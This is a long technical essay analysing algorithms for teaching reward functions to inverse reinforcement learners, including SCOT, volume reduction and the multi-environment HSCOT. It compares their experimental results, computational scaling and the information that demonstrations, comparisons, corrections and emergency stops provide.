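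Random choice looks much worse in Cakmak and Lopes's navigation tasks, where it needed 8 to 16 times as many trajectories to match volume reduction. Those ratios compare how many demonstrations are needed for similar performance, while the 9×9 test compares performance after a similar number of demonstrations. Brown and Niekum say that SCOT significantly reduces the number of pairs needed to teach a policy compared with random sampling, but their table doesn't show how many random pairs would match SCOT. A random teacher would have to demonstrate most of the grid to be fairly sure of including a constraint that only one cell shows.

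The tasks also differ in how widely the useful information is spread across demonstrations. On Cakmak and Lopes's small maps, trajectories from one or two starts provide nearly all of it, and most others follow a route that many rewards would explain. If a learner needs about 16 random trajectories to get a good one, roughly one start in 16 is informative. In the random 9×9 grids, most cells add a constraint of their own, so almost any pair is informative and the number of pairs matters more.

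Volume is also much easier to measure on the small maps. With three features, the chosen demonstrations left regions large enough for a reasonably sized sample to detect. With eight, the region became too small to detect while the learner still had a lot to learn. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, because volume can work well for choosing the first few demonstrations even if it is a poor guide to when the teacher should stop.

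### How far to trust the comparison

Brown and Niekum designed SCOT and also wrote the version of volume reduction that they compared it with. Their change to Cakmak and Lopes's stopping rule should have helped volume reduction. With the original rule's positive threshold, the algorithm would have picked essentially the same demonstrations in the same order but stopped at the same point or earlier, unless the threshold was too low to reach and it never stopped. The original rule would therefore have produced sets that taught the learner no more than those from the modified rule.

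The experiment does not test volume reduction with a better way of measuring small regions, such as hit-and-run sampling. That method draws points from inside the current region, so it could have been used to compare candidates long after a uniform sample had no points left there. The results are therefore stronger evidence against uniform sampling from the cube than against ranking demonstrations by volume.

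Brown and Niekum report averages over 20 replicates, without standard errors or ranges. An average error rate of 19% could mean that the learner made some mistakes in every grid, or that it failed badly in a few and did well in the rest. Small differences, such as the fall from 19.6% to 18.6% between the two largest samples, may be due to chance, but the gap between volume reduction and SCOT is far larger.

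The number of replicates is somewhat uncertain. An average of 20 whole numbers is always a multiple of 0.05, but SCOT's averages of 17.16 and 66.74 pairs are not. Those averages are possible with 50 grids, as are the two error rates, which correspond to 27 and 25 wrong cells out of 4,050. The averages for volume reduction fit 20 grids but not 50. Brown and Niekum may therefore have run SCOT on more grids than volume reduction, so the rows may not all describe the same tasks. This would not explain a gap this large, but it makes close comparisons between rows less reliable.

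The test also covers only one kind of task, small grids with a single active feature in each cell, and one learner, which had a uniform prior. When the demonstrations leave a wide region of possible rewards, a learner's behaviour depends heavily on which reward it chooses. A learner with a good prior might have done much better after volume reduction's few pairs, while the prior matters less with SCOT's larger sets.

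Brown and Niekum's experiment on active learning, in which the learner chooses where to ask for a demonstration, used more grids and whole trajectories. On 100 random ten-by-ten grids with ten features, it compared three ways of choosing queries with random queries and with the sequence SCOT selects. All three performed similarly at first. Later, asking about the state where the learner was least sure of the right action did no better than asking at random. Asking about the state where the learner's current policy risked the largest loss came close to SCOT, even though this learner did not know the true reward. This suggests that a learner with a good query rule can get much of the benefit of an informed teacher. The experiment did not include volume reduction.

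Later papers support parts of the comparison without repeating it. *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (2023) calls SCOT an improved algorithm. This judgement is notable because Lopes, one of the inventors of volume reduction, co-wrote the paper, but it is not a new test. The paper also describes both algorithms as producing a minimal set of demonstrations from which a learner can reliably infer the reward, which does not fit volume reduction's results on the 9×9 grids. *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations* (2021) uses SCOT, but not volume reduction, as a baseline for teaching a different kind of learner, alongside a teacher that picks demonstrations at random and one that knows the learner's current weights.

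In the closest later test, Larian and colleagues compared a multi-environment version of SCOT with uniform random selection under equal budgets. They repeated the experiment ten times, with new environments and rewards each time, and used a max-margin learner instead of a Bayesian one. On their six-by-six grids, the learner had no policy loss in environments it had not seen during teaching when set cover chose the feedback, but a substantial loss when the feedback was chosen at random. This agrees with the random-baseline result in the 9×9 test and extends it to another learner. The later test is not fully independent, because Brown is a co-author, and it too leaves out volume reduction. Larian and colleagues have published their code, which an outside group could use as a starting point for running all three methods on the same grids.

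## How the computation grows with states and features

SCOT was also much faster than volume reduction on the 9×9 grids. Brown and Niekum report these average run times:

| Method | Seconds per grid |
|---|---|
| Volume reduction, 10⁴ samples | 248 |
| Volume reduction, 10⁵ samples | 568 |
| Volume reduction, 10⁶ samples | 1,621 |
| Volume reduction, 10⁷ samples | 10,291 |
| SCOT | 0.97 |
| SCOT, redundant constraints kept | 12.4 |

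With ten million samples, volume reduction took nearly three hours, more than 10,000 times as long as SCOT. SCOT uses linear programs to remove redundant constraints. Without this step, it took 13 times as long because it had far more constraints to cover.

These times partly reflect how Brown and Niekum wrote their code. A thousandfold increase in samples made volume reduction only 42 times slower, so with small samples most of the time must have been spent on work that doesn't depend on the sample size. The times probably also leave out the time spent finding the teacher's policy, since the random baseline also needs that policy and is listed at 0.000 seconds. Counting operations gives a better idea of how each method would scale to larger problems.

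### The cost both methods share

Both methods start by computing one optimal policy and its expected feature counts. A standard way to find the policy is value iteration, which repeatedly updates the Q-value of every action in every state. If S is the set of states and A the set of actions, each sweep makes |S||A| updates. A sweep multiplies the error by at most the discount factor, so with a discount factor of 0.95, about 270 sweeps are enough to reduce the error to a millionth of its starting value. With four actions, those sweeps make about 87,000 updates for 81 states and 10.8 million for 10,000 states.

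Computing the feature counts takes a similar amount of work. The policy is now fixed, so each state has only one action to follow, but it has k numbers to update. With eight features, 270 sweeps update about 175,000 numbers for 81 states and 21.6 million for 10,000 states. One more step gives the counts for every alternative action.

A modern computer can do all this in seconds if each action leads to only a few possible next states. If an action could lead anywhere, each update would involve every state, and the time for a sweep would grow with the square of the number of states. Even when each action has few possible next states, a task can have too many states overall. A task described by ten variables with ten values each has ten billion states, too many for either method to handle without approximation.

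### Selecting demonstrations on larger grids

If every state has a single optimal action, SCOT compares that action with the |A| − 1 others and gets at most |S|(|A| − 1) constraints. With four actions, that is 243 constraints for 81 states and 30,000 for 10,000 states. Ties raise the maximum to |S||A|(|A| − 1), because SCOT then makes these comparisons for each optimal action. After dropping duplicates, SCOT solves one linear program for each remaining constraint.

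Adding states increases both the number of linear programs and their length, since each program includes all the other constraints still on the list. If nearly all the constraints are redundant, the list shrinks steadily during the pass, and the average program contains about half of the original list. The programs then contain about 29,400 constraints in total for 81 states and 450 million for 10,000 states, so a 123-fold increase in states increases the total about 15,000-fold.

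Clarkson's method avoids most of this growth by testing each constraint against only the non-redundant ones found so far. If those don't imply the tested constraint, the algorithm finds a constraint that is certainly non-redundant, which may not be the one tested, and adds it to the list (*Accelerating ERM for data-driven algorithm design using output-sensitive techniques*, 2022). Fukuda, Gärtner and Szedlák called Clarkson's method the fastest in practice in *Combinatorial Redundancy Detection* (2014).

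Finding that new constraint takes a pass through the full list, but only once for each non-redundant constraint. If 50 of the 30,000 constraints are non-redundant, the programs contain at most 1.5 million constraints in total and the passes read another 1.5 million. The sum is at most 3 million, about 150 times fewer than the 450 million in the simple version.

The rest of SCOT takes little computation by comparison. A state-action pair gives the same constraints wherever it appears, so the program can store them once per state. With 10,000 candidates and 50 constraints to cover, scoring every candidate takes at most 500,000 look-ups per round.

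Volume reduction has no list of constraints to prune, but it checks its sampled weight vectors against every candidate in every round. Suppose there are N sampled vectors and |S₀| start states, with K trajectories of H steps from each start. If the algorithm selects n demonstrations, it needs n + 1 rounds, because the last round only establishes that no candidate helps. The number of checks is at most

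(n + 1) · N · |S₀| · K · H · (|A| − 1),

and each check takes k multiplications. Cakmak and Lopes's original version generates its K trajectories only from the chosen start, but it also has to score every start in every round.

With a million samples and single state-action pairs as demonstrations, one round of volume reduction takes up to 243 million checks for 81 starts and 30 billion for 10,000. The number of checks is proportional to the number of starts, so it grows more slowly than the computation in SCOT's simple pruning pass. SCOT would still need much less computation at 10,000 states. Even if a solver read each program's constraints 50 times, it would read 22.5 billion constraints over the whole pass, fewer than volume reduction may check in a single round.

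A better program could avoid much of volume reduction's repeated work. Once a chosen demonstration excludes a weight vector, that vector never becomes possible again, so the program can delete it. If each demonstration leaves a quarter of the vectors, all the later rounds together then take a third as much computation as the first. A candidate's gain also never increases from one round to the next, so the program can treat old gains as upper limits and recheck only the candidates that might still beat the best one found so far.

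These changes could cut run times considerably without changing which demonstrations the algorithm picks. They would not reduce the number of samples it needs, which can grow faster with the number of features than any other part of the computation.

### Why more features need more samples

With two features, a region is easy to measure. Larian and colleagues check every point on a dense grid over a disk of possible weights. But a grid with 100 values per weight has 10,000 points for two weights and 10²⁰ for ten.

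Random sampling avoids the grid, but the regions become very small. Suppose the learner can infer only the sign of each weight from the demonstrations. Each sign constraint halves the cube, so k of them leave 2⁻ᵏ of it. If the learner can also infer the order of the weights from highest to lowest, the share falls by a further factor of k!, the number of possible orders.

| Features | Share left if the signs are known | Share left if the ranking is also known (all weights negative) |
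|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.026% |
| 8 | 0.39% | 1 in 10 million |
| 10 | 0.098% | 1 in 3.7 billion |
| 20 | 1 in 1.05 million | 1 in 2.6 × 10²⁴ |

Estimating a small share p with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100/p points. For the signs alone, this means about 102,000 points with ten features and 105 million with twenty. With twenty features and only a million points, there is a 39% chance that no point lands in the region. Measuring the region for a full ranking of ten features would take about 370 billion points.

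The growth is sometimes slower. The earlier example with 14 rough terrains has 15 features, but the BEC fills 1/15 of the cube because the teacher's policy shows only that the path is better than each rough terrain. The required sample grows exponentially in tasks where the policy reveals something about every weight, which are also the tasks where the learner has the most to learn.

Counting halvings also shows the limit. A million points can be halved only about 20 times before fewer than one is left, regardless of the number of features.

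Brown and Niekum varied the number of features in a 6×6 test with a deterministic teacher, a million samples and six-step trajectories, and averaged the results over 30 runs. As the number of features increased, SCOT selected more state-action pairs, while volume reduction's total levelled off and even fell slightly, so it selected too few pairs from ten features on. Volume reduction also took nearly a thousand times as long as SCOT.

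The limit on halvings would explain why the total levelled off. It may also explain the slight fall, because with more features a trajectory can restrict more independent combinations of weights, so the sample runs out after fewer picks.

The 6×6 test is weaker evidence than the 9×9 comparison because Brown and Niekum report no policy loss for it. They base their claim that volume reduction selected too few pairs on a comparison with SCOT, which can select more than necessary. A six-step trajectory with four actions gives up to 18 constraints, and for sets of that size the greedy bound allows up to 3.5 times the minimum number of trajectories. Still, the number of demonstrations a learner needs is unlikely to fall as the number of unknown weights rises.

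### Whether better volume estimates would help

Zhang (2026), in *Improved Upper and Lower Bounds for Quantum Convex-Body Volume Estimation*, notes that computing a region's volume exactly is #P-hard, even when the region is defined by an explicit list of inequalities. A deterministic algorithm that can only test whether given points lie in the region, and makes a polynomial number of tests, can be wrong by a factor exponential in the number of dimensions.

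Randomised algorithms do much better, and Dyer, Frieze and Kannan found the first one that runs in polynomial time. It starts from a region of known volume, builds a sequence of nested regions, and uses a random walk to estimate the ratio between the volumes of each region and the next. Later algorithms follow the same plan. For k dimensions and a relative error of ε, the best bound for a classical computer is about k^3.5 + k³/ε² questions, up to logarithmic factors.

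The exponential growth therefore comes from sampling the whole cube, and a better method can avoid it. When the number of features goes from 10 to 20, the second term of this bound increases eightfold, while the uniform sample needed to measure the region with known signs increases 1,024-fold.

With k features, hit-and-run sampling takes about k² steps per fresh point from a good start, so 1,000 points with 20 features would need roughly 400,000 steps. This estimate ignores constant and logarithmic factors, which may be large. Uniform sampling would need about a billion points for 1,000 of them to land in the region where all 20 signs are known.

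*A Nearly Quadratic Lower Bound for Linear Optimization over Convex Bodies* (2026) proves that, for some regions, any randomised algorithm that can only test whether points lie in the region needs on the order of k²/log² k tests to determine the volume to within a factor of two. A teacher has the full list of inequalities, so it might do better. The algorithms behind the bound of k^3.5 + k³/ε² have the same problem with ties as hit-and-run, because they assume that the region contains a small ball.

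### How many constraints the features allow

SCOT avoids this problem because it doesn't sample weight vectors. The number of features affects SCOT's computation mainly through the number of non-redundant constraints in its list U. Each pick covers at least one new constraint, so SCOT never selects more demonstrations than there are constraints in U.

With two features, the region is a wedge with at most two edges. If the wedge has an interior, at most two constraints are non-redundant, so SCOT needs at most two demonstrations regardless of grid size. A tie can flatten the wedge to a ray, which takes three constraints to define.

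With k features, the learner needs at least k constraints to limit every combination of weights. With fewer, some direction in the weight space is perpendicular to all the constraints' normals. Moving the weights any distance either way along that direction never violates a constraint, so the region contains a complete line. A region that contains no complete line is called pointed. The fully ranked region in the table is pointed and needs exactly k constraints, one for the sign of the highest weight and k − 1 for the ranking.

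The BEC in the example with 14 rough terrains is not pointed, because adding the same number to all 15 weights doesn't change any comparison, so 14 constraints are enough. When the BEC is pointed, k also sets a minimum number of demonstrations. A state-action pair with four possible actions gives at most three constraints, so teaching a pointed BEC with eight features takes at least three pairs, though a single long trajectory might be enough.

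From three features on, the number of constraints has no upper limit that depends on the features alone. A flat slice through a three-dimensional region is a polygon, which can have any number of sides. Suppose a task has 1,000 separate forks, and the teacher can start at any of them. At each fork, one action leads to a room with features (cos θ, sin θ, 1) and the other to a room with features (0, 0, 0). The task ends in either room, and the angle θ is different at each fork, with the 1,000 angles evenly spaced around a circle. The true weights are (0, 0, 1), so the teacher always chooses the first room. Each fork then shows that

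w₁ cos θ + w₂ sin θ + w₃ ≥ 0.

At w₃ = 1, each of these boundaries touches the unit circle at a different point, so the region is a polygon with 1,000 sides. None of the constraints is redundant, so SCOT has to include demonstrations of all 1,000 forks.

Most of those demonstrations add very little. Ten evenly spaced forks already give a polygon whose area is only 3.4% larger than the final one. In the worst case, a learner whose weights lie at a corner of the ten-sided polygon would choose wrongly at nearly a tenth of the forks, but few of the remaining weights are so extreme. A teacher who can accept a small risk of error would do much better to stop early. The teacher can see this by measuring volume but not by counting covered constraints, because SCOT has covered just 1% of its list after ten forks.

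Merging similar constraints would help a little. The tolerance that *Value Alignment Verification* uses for duplicates would reduce the 1,000 constraints to about 250.

Ordinary tasks may be much easier than this example. The true weights satisfy every constraint, so the constraints' normals all lie within a half-sphere centred on those weights. *Random points in halfspheres* (2015) proves that if points are spread uniformly and independently over a half-sphere, the expected number of extreme points approaches a constant that depends only on the dimension. *Cones generated by random points on half-spheres* (2018) restates this for cones, where the extreme points become the cone's edges, which correspond to the non-redundant constraints. If a task's normals were random in this way, the expected number of non-redundant constraints would level off as states were added. With three features, it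 would level off at π²/2, or about 4.9.

The normals in a real task are neither uniform nor independent, but the 9×9 grids also had short lists of non-redundant constraints. SCOT selected an average of 17.16 state-action pairs, each covering one to three new constraints, which implies an average of between 17 and 51 non-redundant constraints out of a possible 243. *Value Alignment Verification* also reports that the number of non-redundant constraints grew with the number of features on random grids of a fixed size.

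### Continuous states

SCOT cannot list a constraint for every state if the state is continuous, as with the position of a robot arm. Brown and Niekum suggest sampling a representative set of starting states, following the teacher's policy from each, and building both U and the candidate trajectories from these rollouts. They left this for future work in 2019, and in 2026 Larian and colleagues still listed continuous domains as future work for their version of SCOT.

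*Value Alignment Verification* gives some evidence that a few sampled constraints can be enough. In a continuous driving simulation, it built tests from questions about which of two trajectories was better, and each question gave one half-space constraint. One test with perfect accuracy needed only six of the 100 questions asked. However, the experiment judged whether a reward was aligned by how it ranked the trajectories in a larger set of such questions, drawn from more than 1,000. The result therefore shows that a few constraints can replace a large sample, but not that the sample covers every situation a driver might meet.

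If the feature counts are exact, the sampled region always contains the BEC but may be larger. The teacher can estimate how likely a new state is to shrink the region. Suppose 1,000 randomly drawn states produce 30 non-redundant constraints. At most 30 of those states supply a constraint that no other sampled state supplies, and each state was equally likely to be drawn last. The chance that the last state shrank the region was therefore at most about 3%, and the chance for the next state is about the same.

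Policy loss can be large even when the chance of finding something new is low, because the missing states may be rare but important. If only one start in 10,000 leads to a near-collision, a sample of 1,000 starts has about a 90% chance of including none that do. The learner could then know nothing about how the teacher weighs collisions against delay.

Gaps in the sample near an ordinary decision boundary are usually less serious. Suppose an agent starts somewhere on a line of length 1, with equally valuable goals at the two ends, and loses reward equal to the distance it walks. The teacher always walks to the nearer goal, so its choice changes at the midpoint. With 100 random starts, the closest start on each side is typically about 0.01 from the midpoint, and the learner can place the point of indifference somewhere between them. If the learner's estimate is off by 0.01, it chooses wrongly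 from only 1% of starts, where the two goals are almost equally good. Ignoring discounting, its average loss is 0.01², or 0.0001.

This example also shows why exact teaching may be impossible in a continuous space. As the teacher adds starts closer to the midpoint, the constraints from the two sides approach an equation, so the full BEC is flat even if no demonstration shows a tie. No finite set of demonstrations from either side can produce that equation. The same happens wherever the teacher's choice changes at a boundary and the feature counts vary smoothly across it. Even without such a boundary, the BEC may need infinitely many constraints, as it would if the forks in the earlier example covered every angle and the polygon became a circle.

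Sampling also introduces errors into the feature counts. Brown and Niekum note that existing methods can learn these counts in continuous spaces without a model of the environment, but learned counts are approximate. An error tilts the boundary of a constraint and can exclude the true weights. In the six-cell grid with true weights of (−1, −4), the boundary w1 = 2.539·w0 is 7.5 degrees from the true weights, so tilting it further than that toward them would make the learner reject the correct reward. The most informative constraints are the most vulnerable because their boundaries lie closest to the true weights.

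## Covering constraints across several environments and kinds of feedback

SCOT and volume reduction both teach a reward for one environment, but a robot may later have to act on it in another.

Suppose a learner infers from the top-right demonstration in the six-cell grid that a grey cell is at least 2.539 times as bad as a white one, and it chooses weights of (−1, −10). It then moves to a map where two one-way paths lead from the same start to the goal. The short path crosses one grey cell, and the long path has nine white cells, counting the start and the goal. Under the true weights of (−1, −4), the short path has a return of −5.41 and the long one −6.13, so the teacher would take the short path. The learner takes the long path, and its return is 0.72 lower than the teacher's, even though its weights lie inside the grid's BEC.

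If the learner saw the teacher choose the short path on the new map, it would gain the constraint w1 ≥ 4.795·w0. Together, the two environments place the grey penalty between 2.539 and 4.795 times the white penalty, whereas the grid alone sets no upper limit.

Larian and colleagues compare two grids that have the same white and grey features and the same true reward but different layouts. The BEC of the first grid lies strictly inside the BEC of the second. Every reward that explains the optimal behaviour in the first grid therefore also explains the optimal behaviour in the second, but a teacher who uses only the second grid can leave the learner with a reward that fails in the first. They also plotted the BECs for 200 random two-by-three layouts. Some layouts confined the weights to a thin wedge, while others, typically those with more grey cells, left a much larger region.

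### What one environment can never reveal

Larian and colleagues prove that some of this ambiguity remains however much feedback the teacher gives in one environment. Each pair of possible trajectories in that environment has a difference in feature counts. If a second environment has a difference that no combination of these can produce, then some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from the first environment but conflicts with feedback from the second.

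The proof constructs such a reward. It finds a direction u that is perpendicular to every difference d in the first environment but not to all those in the second. For any number ε,

(w* + εu)·d = w*·d,

so adding εu to the true weights changes no comparison in the first environment. A large enough ε, with u pointing the right way, reverses a comparison in the second.

The map with two one-way paths has only two trajectories and so only one difference, d = (−4.316, 0.9). Adding the perpendicular vector u = (0.9, 4.316) to the weights (−1, −4) gives (−0.1, 0.316), and the short path still scores 0.72 higher. In the six-cell grid, however, a learner with these new weights would walk to the grey cell and stay there.

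The theorem gives a sufficient but not necessary condition for ambiguity. The six-cell grid's differences span its two-weight space, so the theorem doesn't apply when the teacher uses that grid, yet its demonstrations still allow the weights (−1, −10). The same seems to be true of the two-grid example that Larian and colleagues use to illustrate the theorem. Their drawings show two constraints for each grid, and any two constraints that aren't parallel span a two-weight space. A second environment can therefore help by tightening a limit on the weights as well as by revealing a new direction.

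The theorem also doesn't prove that the wrong reward causes policy loss. That reward may reverse the ranking of two poor trajectories, neither of which the learner would choose.

### Comparisons, corrections and emergency stops as half-spaces

A teacher can give feedback without demonstrating the task. Larian and colleagues treat each kind of feedback as a choice between trajectories, made with a probability that rises exponentially with the return. If the teacher never errs, a choice of trajectory ξ⁺ over ξ⁻ gives

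w·(Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0,

where Φ(ξ) is the discounted sum of features along ξ. This is a half-space constraint like those from demonstrations. They consider three other kinds of feedback:

- In a comparison, the teacher says which of any two trajectories is better.
- In a correction, the teacher replaces the learner's trajectory with a better one from the same start.
- In an emergency stop, the teacher halts the learner, which shows that staying put is better than carrying on.

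The six-cell grid gives an example of each, again with true weights of (−1, −4).

| Feedback | What the teacher prefers | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration (one trajectory) | the white route from the top right, over every one-action change | w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 2.539·w0, after removing redundant constraints |
| Comparison | a route over six white cells, to going straight from the grey cell to the goal | w1 ≤ 3.786·w0 |
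| Correction | the short route through grey from the top right, to wandering over eight white cells | w1 ≥ 4.317·w0 |
| Emergency stop | staying in the top-right cell, to taking the short route through grey | w1 ≤ w0 |

Together, the comparison and the correction limit the grey penalty to between 3.786 and 4.317 times the white one. These limits leave 0.4% of the square of possible weights, while the full set of demonstrations leaves 4.9%. Demonstrations only show that the best action beats the alternatives, but comparisons and corrections can also rank routes that the teacher would never take.

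The constraint from an emergency stop depends on how long the halted agent is assumed to wait. Larian and colleagues define the halted trajectory to be as long as the original, which gives the constraint in the table, but in their proof the agent waits forever. Waiting forever on a white cell has a return of −10, worse than the −5.41 for crossing grey, so under that definition the teacher would not press the button. In tasks that end, the learner and the teacher need to use the same definition.

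Under either definition, a stop involves only the features on the halted trajectory. If that trajectory never touches mud, the learner cannot tell from the stop how bad mud is.

### One item of feedback and unlimited feedback

Larian and colleagues measured how quickly each kind of feedback shrinks the region of consistent weights in one two-feature grid. They drew between one and 20 random items of each kind, repeated this 100 times for each number, and estimated the share of a disk of weights that remained consistent. Demonstrations left the smallest region for every number of items, and a single demonstration reduced it to a thin wedge. Comparisons came close only at 15 or more items. Corrections and emergency stops levelled off with much larger regions, and stops left the largest.

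This result is per item, and the items differ greatly in size. The top-right trajectory in the six-cell grid compares the teacher's actions with twelve alternatives, but an item of any other kind of feedback gives a single constraint. The random draws also don't show how well a teacher could do by choosing the items.

With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave the smallest region of possible rewards, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. Larian and colleagues prove that comparisons leave a strictly smaller region than any other kind of feedback, provided that at least one comparison rules out rewards that the other kind allows. Their claim that comparisons overtake demonstrations as the budget grows comes from this analysis of unlimited feedback. In their measurements, comparisons had only caught up with demonstrations by the time the budget reached 20 items.

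The proof treats a demonstration as a preference for one trajectory over others, which works when each action has a single possible outcome. When outcomes are random, a demonstration can reveal a constraint that no comparison of trajectories does. Suppose an agent can take outcome B for certain or gamble on an even chance of A or C. Comparisons can show that w_A ≥ w_B ≥ w_C. If the teacher gambles, the learner can also infer that (w_A + w_C)/2 ≥ w_B, which the ranking does not imply.

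### Choosing environments, then feedback

Larian and colleagues extend SCOT to many environments and several kinds of feedback in an algorithm called Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT). The teacher knows the true weights and the dynamics of every training environment. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. List the candidate items of feedback in each training environment and the constraints each item gives.
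2. Pool the constraints from all the environments and remove duplicates.
3. Choose the environment that can supply the most uncovered constraints, and repeat until the chosen environments can supply the whole pool.
4. From the candidates in those environments, choose the item that gives the most uncovered constraints, and repeat until the chosen items cover the pool.

A reward that satisfies the pooled constraints fits the feedback from every training environment. If the demonstrations cover every state, the set of remaining rewards is the intersection of the environments' behavioral equivalence classes (BECs).

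Step 2, as described, does not remove redundant constraints. Removing them matters even more here than in SCOT, because a constraint that is necessary in one environment may be redundant once the pool includes constraints from another. Also, when each item of feedback gives only one constraint, step 4 cannot reduce the number of items, because every distinct constraint in the pool needs its own item. For example, ranking 20 trajectories can produce 190 comparisons, although the 19 between neighbours in the ranking imply all the others.

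The experimental results suggest that the code shortens the pool somehow. With demonstrations, HSCOT needed only four or five of the 40 environments to cover everything. If the pool had kept every distinct constraint, almost every environment would probably have supplied one that no other did, so HSCOT would have needed nearly all 40. Larian and colleagues mention discarding implied constraints when they draw the regions. They may have done the same for the pool, but they do not say so.

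### The price of choosing environments first

HSCOT prioritizes using fewer environments over using fewer items, so it will use any number of extra demonstrations to avoid adding another environment. Suppose a path is better than each of six rough terrains, which gives six constraints. Environment A has six starts, each leading to one fork between the path and a different terrain. Environment B has one corridor with forks for the first three terrains, and environment C has a similar corridor for the other three.

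HSCOT chooses A because A by itself can supply all six constraints, but it then needs six trajectories to cover them. One trajectory in B and one in C would have been enough. With 100 terrains arranged in the same way, HSCOT would use 100 trajectories instead of two. A greedy algorithm that chose directly from all the candidates would find those two trajectories in both cases. The logarithmic bound on greedy set cover still applies to step 4, but only relative to the best choice within the environments already selected.

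Whether this is a good trade depends on how much work it takes to set up an environment. If each one is a physical obstacle course that takes a day to build, six short demonstrations in A take less work than building both B and C. In a simulator, where changing the map takes almost no work, the two trajectories are better. A teacher could handle both cases by giving environments and items separate weights and minimising the weighted total. The weights could also reflect the kind of feedback, since pressing a stop button usually takes less effort than demonstrating a whole task. Larian and colleagues describe HSCOT as requesting low-cost feedback, but its objective counts every item equally.

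### Fifty grid worlds and fifty lava mazes

Larian and colleagues compared HSCOT with uniform random selection on two sets of 50 environments, giving both methods the same budget. One set was six-by-six grids that shared a reward but had different layouts, transitions and features. The other was mazes with lava, where the reward had weights of −1 for distance to the goal, −8 for being on lava, −2 for being next to lava and −0.05 for each step.

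In each set, they kept ten environments out of the teaching and measured held-out regret, the policy loss averaged over those ten environments.

HSCOT's zero regret in the unseen grids held for every kind of feedback. In the mazes, held-out regret was almost zero with HSCOT, while uniform selection again left clear regret. HSCOT also used slightly fewer environments, on average over ten runs:

| Feedback | Grids, HSCOT | Grids, uniform | Mazes, HSCOT | Mazes, uniform |
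|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

Most of these differences are small, and the one for corrections in the mazes is well within the variation between runs. The regret results are more informative, since they show that a learner can learn much more from a similar number of environments if the teacher chooses them well.

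Larian and colleagues do not report how many items HSCOT selected, but the number can be estimated from the uniform baseline. If each random item was equally likely to come from any of the 40 training environments, using 5.2 environments on average implies a budget of five or six demonstrations. The 15 mazes used for emergency stops imply 18 or 19 stops. These rough estimates suggest that the budgets were small, and random selection is most likely to miss something important when the budget is small.

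The small number of environments needed may also explain why the learner did so well in new ones, which the teacher cannot plan for. If about four of the 40 grids can supply every constraint in the pool, then at most about four grids have a constraint that no other grid supplies. A new grid from the same source therefore has roughly a one-in-ten chance of adding a new constraint. For emergency stops in the mazes, the same reasoning gives about three in ten. This reasoning would not apply to environments of a different kind, such as mazes with a hazard that never appeared during teaching.

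Emergency stops were also the only feedback that left regret in Larian and colleagues' maps of individual mazes. Averaged over all 50 mazes, regret was 0.188 with stops and zero with the other three kinds, and some of the high-regret mazes were available for teaching. HSCOT nevertheless covered every constraint in its pool for every kind of feedback. For stops, that pool presumably contained only constraints that stops can show, so covering it did not narrow the region to the BEC.

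Stops did better than comparisons in the mazes when the items were chosen at random, although comparisons had done better in the two-feature grid. Larian and colleagues explain that the stops came mostly when the agent was about to enter lava, which carries by far the largest penalty, while random pairs of trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched. A kind of feedback that leaves a large region can therefore still prevent the most heavily penalized mistakes.

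The experiments don't show which part of HSCOT gives it its advantage, because they don't test a version that chooses items directly from all environments or one that chooses environments well but items at random. They also omit volume reduction, which could handle this problem with little change because it can check its sampled weight vectors against constraints from any environment. The maze reward has only four weights, few enough for sampling to remain practical for at least the first few picks.

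All the environments had deterministic transitions, and the feedback contained no mistakes. A wrong answer in any one environment would add a false constraint to the pool and could exclude the true reward everywhere. *Mavrl* (2026) avoids hard constraints by giving each kind of feedback its own likelihood and inferring a probability distribution over rewards, so a mistake can make the true reward less likely without ruling it out. But it only learns from feedback it has already received, and Larian and colleagues leave choosing noisy feedback across environments to future work.

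## Learners and teachers unlike those the algorithms assume

SCOT and volume reduction assume a learner that remembers every constraint and rejects any reward that violates one. Such a learner gains nothing from seeing the same demonstration twice, so a good teaching set contains no repeats. People and many learning algorithms do need repetition. Some learners choose their own examples, and many teachers are people who pick demonstrations by intuition.

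### Learners that change a little at a time

Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that keeps a single weight vector and adjusts it after each demonstration. With a linear reward, the update is essentially

w ← w + η(Φ(ξ) − μ_L),

where Φ(ξ) is the discounted sum of features along the demonstrated trajectory and η is the step size. The vector μ_L holds the feature counts the learner would expect from its own behaviour if it began in the same state. A feature's weight therefore rises if the teacher collects more of that feature than the learner would, and falls if the teacher collects less.

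In the six-cell grid, suppose such a learner starts with weights of (−1, −1), uses a step size of 0.1, and always takes its best route. (The learner in the paper acts partly at random, which changes the numbers but not the conclusion.) From the top-right cell it would cut through grey, so the teacher's demonstration changes its weights by 0.1 × (2.2851, −0.9), to (−0.77, −1.09). Grey is now 1.4 times as bad as white, but the learner still cuts through because the ratio is below 2.539. A second showing raises the ratio to 2.2 and a third to 4.0, so the learner goes around only after three showings, whereas SCOT would have stopped after one.

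Kamalaruban and colleagues designed two teachers that adapt to this kind of learner's progress. The omniscient teacher has access to the learner's current weights, its update rule, and target weights that would make it behave well. At each step, the teacher picks the demonstration that will bring the learner's weights closest to the target. The number of demonstrations this teacher needs to bring the policy loss below ε grows only in proportion to log(1/ε).

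This guarantee requires the teacher to have, at every step, a demonstration that pushes the weights almost straight towards the target. The allowed deviation shrinks in proportion to ε⁴, so halving the acceptable loss, ε, makes it 16 times smaller. The teacher can only show trajectories that follow its own optimal policy, and there may not be one that meets this condition.

The blackbox teacher doesn't know the learner's weights or update rule, so it estimates the learner's policy by testing the learner at regular intervals. It then picks the demonstration with the largest gap, under the true reward, between the teacher's return and the return the learner would get from the same start. This gap is the learner's policy loss, which neither SCOT nor volume reduction measures. If the learner in the six-cell grid has weights of (−1, −2) and the true weights are (−1, −4), the gap is 1.31 for the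 top-right cell and zero everywhere else. The blackbox teacher would keep showing the top-right demonstration until the learner stopped cutting through grey.

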